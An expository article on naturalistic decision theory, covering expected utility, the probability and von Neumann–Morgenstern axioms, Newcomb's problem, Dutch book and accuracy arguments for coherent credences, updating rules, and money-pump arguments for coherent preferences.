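# Naturalistic decision theory: choice in a physical world, and coherence conditions as criticisms of agents

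## Background: coherence conditions and choice in a physical world

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between options when it is unsure what will come of them. An agent is a system that an observer describes as having beliefs and preferences and as choosing between options. Naturalistic decision theory asks what becomes of this study once the agent counts as one more part of the physical world, under the same laws as everything else. (It is distinct from "naturalistic decision making", the branch of psychology that studies how experts such as firefighters decide in the field.)

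A woman about to go for a long walk wonders whether to bring an umbrella. From her point of view, she has two options and reasons for each. An umbrella is a nuisance on a dry day, but getting soaked is worse. She weighs these reasons and takes the umbrella. The same events can also be described in physical terms. Light from a grey sky reaches her eyes, signals travel along her nerves, her brain cells change state as the laws of physics and chemistry require, and her hand closes around the handle. This description includes successive states of her body and its surroundings, but no options.

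Both accounts seem true, but they are hard to reconcile, because the first requires two things that she can do and the second appears to allow only one. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) traces the worry to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who in 1963 reported a "familiar objection" that people who make "genuine choices between genuine alternatives" cannot also be physical systems that evolve by natural law. Herrmann takes the task of a naturalised decision theory to be modelling an agent who regards herself as both a decision maker and part of nature. Artificial intelligence researchers have a related notion, the embedded agent, which is smaller than its environment and has no fixed boundary separating it from that environment.

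Determinism sharpens the worry. It is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, whether or not anyone could work out the result. If it is true, the state of the world a million years ago already settled what the woman would do about the umbrella. The problem remains even if determinism is false, because Sellars's objection also covers statistical laws, and a chance event in a nerve cell looks no more like an option than a settled one does.

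The physical picture also makes the standards of decision theory harder to explain. Many of these standards are coherence conditions, which require an agent's beliefs or preferences to fit together in certain ways, whatever they are about. A stone that rolls downhill does not violate these conditions. If an agent too is only matter obeying laws, we need to explain what it means to say that the agent has gone wrong.

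### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The umbrella case appears with numbers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The walker has credence 0.6 that it will rain. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella has utility 5 for her, being wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

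- Taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leaving it: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

According to expected utility theory, she should take the umbrella. Suppose instead that the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. A ranking of outcomes therefore isn't enough to determine what she should do. The utilities must also represent how much better one outcome is than another, much as degrees represent differences in temperature. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because replacing every utility u with au + b, where a is greater than 0, never changes which option the theory recommends.

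### The probability axioms

On the standard view, credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability. P(A) is the credence in a proposition A, and Ω is the proposition that is true however things turn out.

1. No credence is negative: P(A) ≥ 0.
2. What is bound to be true has credence 1: P(Ω) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the two: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

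It follows that P(A) + P(not A) = 1, so someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain breaks the axioms. The third axiom needs its proviso because adding probabilities can otherwise count the same outcome twice. For a fair die, "even" has probability 1/2 and "above four" has probability 1/3, but "even or above four" has probability 2/3, not 5/6, because a six makes both true. We will also need conditional probability for Newcomb's problem. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B), and is defined only when P(B) is above zero.

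The axioms do not require a person's credences to fit the weather. A person with credence 0.99 in rain over the Sahara tomorrow satisfies them as long as her credence in no rain is 0.01.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The best-known conditions on preferences were published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The options are lotteries, which offer prizes with stated probabilities. A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ~ B means that she is indifferent between them, and pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

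1. Completeness. The agent can compare any two options: A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
2. Transitivity. If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
3. Continuity. If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.
4. Independence. Mixing the same third option into both sides changes nothing: for any C and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≼ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≼ pB + (1 − p)C.

Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Some people object to this when the bad outcome is death and the gain is $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the usual reply that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

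According to the theorem, an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. We can illustrate the proof with an agent who likes holidays in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We assign Cardiff utility 1 and Amsterdam utility 0. By continuity, there is some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, that she finds exactly as good as Bangkok for sure. If that chance is 3/4, we assign Bangkok utility 3/4. By independence, we can replace Bangkok, wherever it appears as a prize, with the equivalent gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of Cardiff, which equals the lottery's expected utility. She prefers the lottery in which this chance is higher.

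This is a strong result from modest assumptions, and readers easily take it to prove more than it does. The utilities summarise the agent's preferences, but the proof does not show that she computes them or that they caused her choice. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) gives the analogy of a cash machine, which one can represent as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. Its second example concerns theorems that derive both credences and utilities from preferences, such as that of the statistician Leonard Savage. A blow on the head leaves Sherlock Holmes with Moriarty's credences and utilities but his own old preferences. He now believes that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her endangered, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him the credences and utilities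 he had before the blow. More generally, preferences that fit an expected utility maximiser with probabilistic credences also fit an agent with other credences and another rule of choice.

The theorem also doesn't justify comparing one person's utilities with another's, because each person's scale has its own zero and unit. It takes the probabilities of the prizes as given, and it assumes the four axioms without showing that a rational agent must satisfy them.

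### Descriptions, instructions and criticisms

What the axioms are for is a separate matter, and a case that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s is a good one to test the answers on. A person draws one of a hundred tickets, and chooses first between L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
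| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 is a sure thing, and L3 to L4 because they may well get nothing either way. No utility function yields both preferences, since the first requires that 0.34 u($2,400) be greater than 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and the second requires the reverse. Together, the preferences violate independence, because the two choices differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in each pair offer the same prize.

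As a description of behaviour, the theory is therefore false of many people. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, thought his own postulates "crude and shallow" as descriptions, though useful for predicting other people's behaviour within limits. He compared them to logic, which, if treated as psychology, implies that anyone who believes the axioms of mathematics also believes all their consequences and would never need to study the subject. Logic fails as a description of how people think, but this doesn't undermine it as a standard for reasoning.

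The same axioms might instead be instructions to work out the expected utility of each option and pick the highest, but nobody can follow them. Applied in full, the theory would require a person to consider every policy for the rest of her life, in every state the world might be in, and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that applying the principle is beyond human powers even for a picnic or a game of chess. Defenders of expected utility often don't offer it as a procedure. An Encyclopedia.com entry, *Decision Theory*, presents it as a way to assess the results of whatever procedure the agent used.

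That is close to a third reading, which treats the conditions as criticisms. Here, to criticize an agent is to show that its attitudes conflict with one another or defeat its own aims. Savage distinguished only an empirical and a normative interpretation, but the main use he announced for his postulates was "to police my own decisions for consistency". (He also hoped to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones, which is closer to instruction.) His example is a person who prefers f to g, g to h, and h to f. He wrote that when someone pointed out such a triple among his own preferences, he felt uncomfortable, much as he did when he learned that his beliefs were contradictory, and he found it easy to reverse one of the three. The postulate showed him the conflict but left him to choose which preference to reverse. The researcher Jessica Taylor has proposed treating coherence conditions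 in general this way.

The difference between instruction and criticism matters a good deal when the agent is a physical system. Advice to take the umbrella seems to presuppose that the walker could either take it or leave it, which is where the inside and outside descriptions seem to conflict. Criticism presupposes less. If three preferences form a circle, they do so whether or not their owner could have had others. One may object that criticism is pointless unless its target can respond, but a physical system can respond. Savage discovered the circle, and the discovery caused him to change his mind. Criticism can therefore have effects in a deterministic world, though this leaves open whether Savage could have ignored it.

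On the third reading, a criticism has to succeed by the agent's own standards, so it may fail with an agent who sees no conflict. Savage imagined an opponent who says that the postulates offend his taste and that he would rather follow his taste, and admitted that he did not see how to refute him. Many people with Allais's preferences look at the table, follow the argument and remain content with their preferences. Independence is to that extent a weaker criticism than transitivity. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argued more broadly that Savage's case for his postulates depends heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted. If he is right, the normative use of the conditions depends more on psychology than the comparison with logic suggests.

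### Newcomb's problem and two rules of choice

The formula for expected utility multiplies each outcome's utility by that outcome's probability if the agent takes the option, and that "if" has more than one possible meaning. The difference doesn't matter in the umbrella case, but it does in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A predictor offers a person an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the closed box alone ("one-box") or both boxes ("two-box"). The predictor forecast the choice earlier, and put the million in the closed box only if the forecast was one-boxing. Whichever choice the person makes, the probability that the forecast was correct is 0.9.

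| | Million in closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It weights each state S of the world by its probability given the act A, so that the value of A is the sum of P(S | A) × u(A and S). Counting a dollar as one unit of utility:

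- One-boxing: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act it expects to cause the best outcome. CDT weights each state outside the agent's influence by its unconditional probability P(S), which is the same for both acts. If x is the credence that the million is in the box, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000x and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000x + 1,000. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing by exactly $1,000, whatever x is.

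The rules disagree because the choice is evidence about the contents of the box but does not affect them. Where acts and states are probabilistically independent, as umbrellas and rain are, P(S | A) equals P(S) and the two rules normally agree. Defenders of EDT point out that nine in ten one-boxers leave with $1 million and nine in ten two-boxers leave with $1,000. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and that every one-boxer could have had $1,000 more.

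With these sums, EDT favours one-boxing as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. A forecaster who knows people moderately well might manage that without supernatural powers, even if determinism is false. The predictor has a rough version of the outside description of the agent and has acted on it, and EDT lets the agent use that description too. In Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT, an act is a proposition like any other, with a probability as well as a desirability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it is as if the agent assessed her own options from a third-person perspective. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object that a person who is freely deciding whether to do something should not assign a probability to her doing it. If they are right, P(A) does not exist while she deliberates, and neither does the ratio P(S and A)/P(A) on which EDT depends. CDT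 does not need probabilities for acts, so it can leave the agent's own choice out of her picture of the world.

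## A bettor whose probabilities do not add up

Evidential and causal decision theory both start from an agent's credences and assume that these obey the axioms of probability. The best-known argument that credences should obey the axioms concerns betting. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched it in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s.

Suppose a bettor has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. The argument assumes that a credence fixes a price, so she values two tickets at 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, and will buy or sell either at that price. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so she gets $1 back and loses 20 cents, whatever the weather. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from her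 for 80 cents, and she would have to pay out $1.

This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by an agent's own credences but together guarantee her a loss. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that the bookmaker need not be clever or even hostile, since a fool could sell her the same tickets by accident. The bookmaker also doesn't need to know anything about the weather, and the bettor could find the problem herself without checking it.

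### The theorem and its converse

The same trick works against any bettor who violates the third axiom. Let A and B be propositions that cannot both be true. The bettor's prices are p for a ticket on A, q for a ticket on B and r for a single ticket on "A or B".

| | Tickets on A and on B | Ticket on "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | $1 | $1 |
| B is true | $1 | $1 |
| Neither is true | $0 | $0 |
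| Her price | p + q | r |

The pair of tickets and the single ticket pay the same amount in every case. If r is greater than p + q, the bookmaker sells her the single ticket and buys the pair from her. The payouts cancel, so she loses r − (p + q). If r is smaller, he reverses the trades. If her credence is 0.2 that one party will win an election, 0.3 that a second will, and 0.6 that one or the other will, she loses 10 cents on each round.

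The other two axioms are simpler. A person with a negative credence will pay someone to take a ticket off her hands, and may then have to pay out on it too. A person with credence 0.9 in something that is bound to be true will sell a ticket on it for 90 cents and then must pay the buyer $1.

The Dutch book argument would not support the axioms if people who obeyed them could also be made to lose in every outcome. Hájek points out that everyone who breaks the axioms will die, which is no reason to obey them, since everyone who obeys them will die too. The argument therefore needs a converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. It says that if a person's credences obey the axioms, no Dutch book exists against her at her own prices. Each bet at those prices has an expected value of zero for her, so any finite collection of them does too, whereas a collection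 that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected value.

"Every outcome" must mean every outcome that logic allows, or something close to it. Water is H₂O, and on a common view it could not have been anything else, so a bet that it is not H₂O is certain to lose. But a chemist who had not yet seen the evidence could reasonably be less than sure that water is H₂O.

### The loss of money

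The theorem is about prices, and we need a further argument to show that something is wrong with the bettor. On the practical reading, her fault is that she is vulnerable to a set of bets that would lose her money whatever happens.

One objection to this reading is that she may never meet such a bookmaker, and can decline to bet if she does. Hájek compares her with a traveller who could avoid the risk of a painful death in Venice by never going there. The mere possibility of such a death is a poor reason to stay away. Whether the traveller should go depends on how likely it is and how much she wants to see the city. The axioms of probability cannot require the bettor to believe that there are many predatory bookmakers nearby.

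Some philosophers have therefore imagined a bettor who must post her odds and accept whichever side of the bet an opponent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a case in which good odds and good beliefs still differ. The bettor must post a price for a $1 bet on a complicated formula. She knows the formula is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which, so a credence of 0.5 seems sensible. Yet if she posts 50 cents, an opponent who knows the answer is sure to win 50 cents from her, whereas if she posts $1 or nothing, she might be exactly right and lose nothing.

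Incoherent credences also make sure gains possible. If the bookmaker offers to buy the rain and no-rain tickets from our bettor at 60 cents each, she receives $1.20, pays out $1 and makes 20 cents in any weather. Hájek gives the name "Czech Book" argument to the parallel argument that people ought to violate the axioms. He replies that people accept bets that favour them as well as bets that are merely fair. Someone with the coherent credences 0.6 and 0.4 would also sell both tickets at 60 cents, because she thinks the price of the no-rain ticket generous, and she would make the same 20 cents. A coherent bettor can therefore make all the same sure gains while avoiding the sure loss.

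That restores the asymmetry between loss and gain, but the bettor may still never meet a bookmaker. Even a certain loss would not show that the bettor's credences were bad as beliefs. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone whose credences break the axioms. Having incoherent credences would be foolish under such a regime, but we could not conclude from this that they were bad as beliefs.

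### One thing with two values

Ramsey mentioned the bookmaker only in passing. He objected mainly that the choices of a person who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered", which he thought absurd. Brian Skyrms took this up in the 1980s and argued that the Dutch book only dramatises an existing fault.

In the rain case the fault is easy to see. The two tickets together are as good as a dollar, since one of them must pay. The bettor values a dollar at a dollar, but when it comes to her as two tickets she will pay $1.20 for it. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls this "divided-mind inconsistency": giving the same thing two different valuations at the same time, where both valuations guide choice. The bookmaker merely sells her the thing at the higher value and buys it back at the lower. (A money pump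 exploits conflicting preferences by a similar series of trades.)

On this reading the objections about bookmakers are much weaker, because she puts two values on one dollar whether or not anybody trades with her. The Czech Book is no longer a difficulty either, as the 20 cents she gains from the bookmaker comes from the same discrepancy. Armendt also allows that the inconsistency may be minor, that a large reward might make it worth having, and that a person who exhibits it need not be confused or blameworthy. The flaw is in her set of judgements, and pointing it out is criticism in the sense introduced earlier, since it requires no standard beyond the values she places on the tickets.

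It does require that she value the pair at the sum of its parts. Armendt separates two equalities that the argument needs:

1. The value of the A ticket plus the value of the B ticket equals the value of the two held together.
2. The value of the two held together equals the value of the single ticket on "A or B".

Consistency supports valuing the pair of tickets the same as the single ticket, because they are the same bet. It doesn't obviously support valuing the pair at the sum of the tickets' separate values. For example, a man has $2 and can take a bus home for $1, but he would prefer a cab, which costs $6. He is willing to risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on six, and he would accept the same bet on five. He won't make both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that choice. Similarly, the rain bettor might value each ticket at 60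 cents on its own and the pair at exactly $1, and she would then turn down the bookmaker's offer.

Armendt replies that dollars are a poor measure of what matters to the man, and that we should state the payoffs in utility. If a person still gives compounded losses extra weight, her odds should also shift when a single bet doubles in size, yet her beliefs about the weather shouldn't depend on how much money is at stake. He grants that this deals only with cases in which a combination is worth less than its parts. The opposite happens when someone would pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones covering the same risks.

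Moving to utility also creates a problem. Utilities are usually defined through a representation theorem, and a theorem like Ramsey's or Savage's already yields credences that obey the axioms. Hájek observes that this threatens to make the Dutch book argument redundant. Infinite packages raise a separate problem, because a person can apparently approve of every member of one and reject the whole without any inconsistency. In a case that Hájek takes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and will have Eve expelled from the Garden only if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, but taking all of them is a disaster.

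The argument also has a gap in its step from credences to prices. It assumes that the bettor will pay 60 cents for the rain ticket because her credence in rain is 0.6. But if she calculates her expected gain using both her credences, 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, she will refuse. She gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 cents if it doesn't, so she gets 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents. The usual formula gives zero only because it replaces her credence in no rain with 1 − 0.6. The philosopher Brian Hedden pointed out that the argument thereby assumes a good part of its conclusion. If she always calculates her net gains using both credences, she will bet exactly as if they were 0.5 and 0.5, and no Dutch book on the weather will work against her.

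But by the same method, she values a gift of 60 cents at 0.6 × 60 + 0.6 × 60 = 72 cents if she thinks of it as 60 cents in the rain and 60 cents in the dry. Unless she always divides things up in the same way, she is back to giving one thing two values.

### Beliefs without bets

Christensen objects to any account that places the fault in the bettor's preferences. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), he imagines agents that have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them is more confident of P than of "P or Q", its beliefs are plainly flawed, and it would be odd to explain the flaw by the bets the agent would make if it had preferences.

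He proposes that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, whether or not the person who holds it is disposed to bet. If a single set of beliefs sanctions odds that together guarantee a loss, something is wrong with those beliefs. In *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Howson (1993) offers a related account, in which having credence 0.6 in rain means thinking that a price of 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains gives neither side an advantage. Bets that together guarantee a loss cannot all be fair, so the bettor is wrong about at least one of them.

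The formula that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood is a problem for Howson, because a person can have credence 0.5 in it while knowing that 50 cents is not the fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also doubts that Christensen has removed preferences from the argument. Whether losing money counts against an agent depends on what it values, so the defect lies in its beliefs and preferences together.

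James Joyce took a different route in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), which replaces bets with accuracy. Assign a proposition the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to that value, and one way to measure inaccuracy is to square each gap and add up the squares. For the bettor's credences and the nearest coherent pair:

| Credences (rain, no rain) | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
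|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

The coherent pair is more accurate however the weather turns out. To see why, plot the pair of credences as a point on a square. The coherent pairs lie on the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the two ends of that line represent the two ways the weather can turn out. Moving a point that is off the line perpendicularly onto it brings the point closer to both ends. A point already on the line can move closer to one end only by moving away from the other. More generally, for any finite set of propositions, incoherent credences always have a coherent rival that is more accurate in every outcome, and coherent credences never do.

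The bettor can accept this criticism without caring about money, provided that she wants her beliefs to be accurate. But the argument depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we add up the gaps without squaring them, both pairs in the table score exactly 1 whether or not it rains, so the incoherent bettor does no worse. Joyce replies that a reasonable measure must meet certain conditions, which the unsquared measure fails. The unsquared measure does have an odd consequence. Someone with credences 0.6 and 0.4 expects an inaccuracy of 0.96 from her own credences and only 0.80 from being certain of rain, so by her own estimate she should become certain of rain.

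A second difficulty is that the rival credences may fit the bettor's evidence badly. Suppose she has excellent evidence that the chance of rain is 0.6. The sensible repair is to keep that credence and lower her credence in a dry day to 0.4. But this pair scores 0.72 if the day is dry, which is worse than the 0.52 she started with. Every pair that beats hers whether or not it rains would require her to give up 0.6 for rain. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have pressed this worry that accuracy can conflict with evidence. As with Savage's circle of preferences, proving that her credences conflict doesn't show which one she should revise.

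### Changes of mind

Everything so far concerns credences that a person holds at one time. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for changing them, an agent who learns B and nothing more should set her new credence in A to her old conditional credence P(A | B). Paul Teller published a Dutch book argument for this rule in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis.

Suppose that a cricket fan has credence 0.5 that it will rain (B), and credence 0.8 that the match will be cancelled (A) given that it rains. However, she plans to have credence of only 0.6 in a cancellation if she learns that it is raining. The bookmaker sells her two bets today and may return for another tomorrow:

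1. She pays 80 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the match is cancelled. If it doesn't rain, the bookmaker calls the bet off and refunds her.
2. She pays 10 cents for a bet that pays 20 cents if it rains.
3. If it rains, the bookmaker buys from her, at her new price of 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the match is cancelled.

If it stays dry, she gets her 80 cents back and loses the 10 cents. If it rains, she makes 10 cents on the rain bet, but she has bought a cancellation ticket for 80 cents and sold one for 60, which costs her 20 cents whether or not the match goes ahead. She therefore loses 10 cents in every case. In general, the loss is P(B) multiplied by the gap between P(A | B) and the planned credence. If the planned credence is higher than P(A | B), the bookmaker reverses the bets. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a similar case with a sure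 loss of two cents.

The argument criticises an agent's plan for updating, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) accordingly describes conditionalization as a norm on such plans. Ian Hacking noticed in 1967 that a person who changes her credences without following a rule gives the bookmaker nothing to exploit in advance, although Hájek adds that the bookmaker might still find the right bets by luck. The theorem also needs assumptions about what evidence she might receive, a point that Dmitri Gallow (2019) develops. In the usual version, the things she might learn form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true.

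Howson thinks the argument is unsound, and he has a good counterexample. A woman is certain of A, but has reason to fear that a brain lesion will make her doubt it by tomorrow. Let B be the proposition that her credence in A tomorrow will be some number r below 1. Because she is certain of A now, her credence in A given B is 1. But if B is true, her credence in A tomorrow will be r. She can foresee that she will violate conditionalization, yet she seems to be reasoning perfectly well.

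His diagnosis, which he credits to Christensen, is that the bookmaker combines odds the bettor accepts today with odds she will accept tomorrow, though she may never think them all fair at the same time. Christensen compares this with a married couple who disagree. If a husband has credence 0.7 in rain and his wife has 0.5, a bookmaker can sell him a $1 ticket on rain for 70 cents and buy one from her for 50. Their joint account loses 20 cents whether or not it rains, even though neither of them is irrational.

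Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, resists the distinction. In computer science, a Byzantine failure occurs when a faulty component sends arbitrary values to the others and nothing corrects them. Miller argues that Dutch books at a single time, Dutch books over time and disagreements between equally qualified people all arise from such failures, so there is no principled reason to count only the first as a breach of ideal rationality. The comparison suits an agent who is a physical system, since her brain on Monday and her brain on Tuesday can fail to agree much as two processors can. But the faults still differ even if they share a cause, because the rain bettor gives a dollar two values at once and the woman with the lesion never does.

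Bas van Fraassen extended the argument in 1984 to the reflection principle, which concerns what an agent expects to believe later. If P is her credence function now and P′ her credence function at some later time, then

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r.

Under this principle, her present credence in A should be 0.9 on the supposition that she will later have credence 0.9 in A. A bookmaker can exploit violations with the same three bets, with r in place of the planned credence. But the woman with the lesion violates the principle, and so do people with ordinary memories. Miller reports Talbott's example of a person who is now confident about what she had for breakfast but expects to be much less confident in a year. It would be absurd for her to conclude that her present credence should depend on what she will have forgotten.

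Simon Huttegger has defended reflection by arguing that the Dutch book against an agent who violates it reveals a departure from rational learning somewhere between her present credences and the ones she foresees, but doesn't show that her present credences are faulty. When she expects to change her mind because of new evidence, she can treat her future credence as that of a better-informed person. When she expects to change it because of a lesion, she should treat her future credence as an event in her brain that has no authority over what she believes now. This reading fits the breakfast and lesion cases well, since both involve a change that isn't learning, though it may be harsh to call forgetting a breakfast irrational. An agent who regards herself as part of nature will need to make the distinction often, because she can predict both kinds of change in her own credences.

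### Whether incoherence is a fault

Suppose the bettor concedes that her credences do not fit together and asks why that should trouble her. John Broome, in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), holds that the requirements of rationality apply to combinations of attitudes. Rationality requires her not to have credence 0.6 in both rain and no rain, but it doesn't require her to lower either one in particular. A rule requiring her to have credence 0.4 in no rain because she has 0.6 in rain would be too strong, since her 0.6 might be groundless, and she could then use it to justify another belief. Broome believes that people have reason to satisfy the requirements of rationality, but acknowledges that he cannot prove it.

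In *Why Be Rational?* (2005) and later work, Niko Kolodny argues that there is no reason to be coherent as such, and that apparent reasons for coherence are really reasons for particular attitudes. If the weather data support credence 0.6 in rain, they also support 0.4 in no rain, so the data give the bettor reason to revise her credence in no rain to 0.4. On this view, her incoherence is a sign that she has gone wrong somewhere, much as a fever is a sign of illness, and she needs no further reason to avoid incoherence itself.

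Defenders of coherence reply that evidence is often less exact than this. Suppose the data allow any credence in rain from 0.4 to 0.6, and therefore any credence in no rain from 0.4 to 0.6. Each of the bettor's credences is then permissible on its own, but the pair is still wrong. Kolodny could answer that evidence supports whole sets of credences, and that the data never permitted this pair. But this seems to put the requirement of coherence into the account of what evidence supports, when the aim was to do without it. Alex Worsnip, in *Fitting Things Together* (2021), concludes that coherence is a kind of rationality distinct from responding to reasons. Michael Bratman, who is mainly concerned with intentions, ties the reason for coherence to self-government, because a person with conflicting intentions has no settled view from which to direct her own conduct.

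Kolodny's explanation is also hard to apply when someone is incoherent but has used her evidence well. Suppose someone has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof, and has credence 0.9 in it because mathematicians have searched for centuries without finding a counterexample. If the axioms require certainty in every mathematical truth, she violates them, and a bookmaker could sell her a losing bet. But her credence is not a sign that she has misjudged her evidence. Raising her credence to 1 would make her coherent on this point, but she would then be certain of something she had no proof of.

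## A trader whose preferences form a cycle or have gaps

Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's credences, not her preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms constrain preferences, so they need a separate defence. The best-known one considers an agent who trades rather than one who bets.

Suppose a trader in 1955 can hold one of three university contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an assistant professorship at $6,000, and C is an associate professorship at $5,500. When two salaries are far apart she goes by the money, and when they are close she goes by rank. She therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. She starts with A. The dean offers her B in exchange for A and one dollar, and she accepts. He then offers her C for B and another dollar, and finally A for C and a third dollar. She accepts these offers too, which leaves her with her original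 contract and three dollars less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

This is a money pump. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments* and tries to defend all four axioms with arguments of this kind. He assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up something to get it, even if only a tiny amount. A trader who would give up nothing could escape the pump by never paying.

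### Looking ahead

The trader in this story treats each offer as if it were the last. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that she could see what was coming and refuse. If she doesn't know which offers are coming, her loss may only show that the dean knows more than she does. If she does know, she can work backwards from the last offer, a method that game theorists call backward induction:

1. At the third offer she would hold C, and she would pay to get A.
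2. At the second offer, accepting C would therefore leave her with A and three dollars less. She would rather keep B, so she would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting therefore means ending up with B for one dollar. She prefers this to A, so she accepts.

She pays a dollar for a post she likes better than her own, and stops there. Nobody has exploited her.

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this objection by making the exploiter persistent. Suppose the swaps to B and C are now free, and only the swap back to A costs a dollar. There are three rounds, and the dean repeats any offer the trader turns down. In the last round she has no later offers to think about, so she accepts whatever he proposes.

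| Answers in rounds 1 and 2 | Contract before round 3 | Offer in round 3 | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | C | A, for $1 | A, less $1 |
| Yes, no | B | C | C |
| No, yes | B | C | C |
| No, no | A | B | B |

If she says yes in round 1, round 2 is in effect a choice between C and A less a dollar, and she prefers A less a dollar. If she says no in round 1, round 2 is a choice between C and B, and she prefers C. So round 1 is in effect a choice between A less a dollar and C. She says yes, and two rounds later she has paid a dollar for the contract she already had. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, points out that refusing the first deal doesn't secure the status quo, because she might accept a later one.

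This pump has a weakness. The trader must assume that she would still choose rationally in round 2 even if she had just made an irrational choice in round 1. If she expected to blunder after a blunder, her calculation would come out differently. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by asking for the money first:

1. She may pay $1 to keep A, which ends the trading.
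2. If she declines, she may swap A for C, which also ends the trading.
3. If she declines again, she may swap A for B or keep A.

She would take B at the third offer, so at the second she would take C, which she prefers to B. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with C. She prefers A less a dollar to C, so she pays the dollar, even though she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

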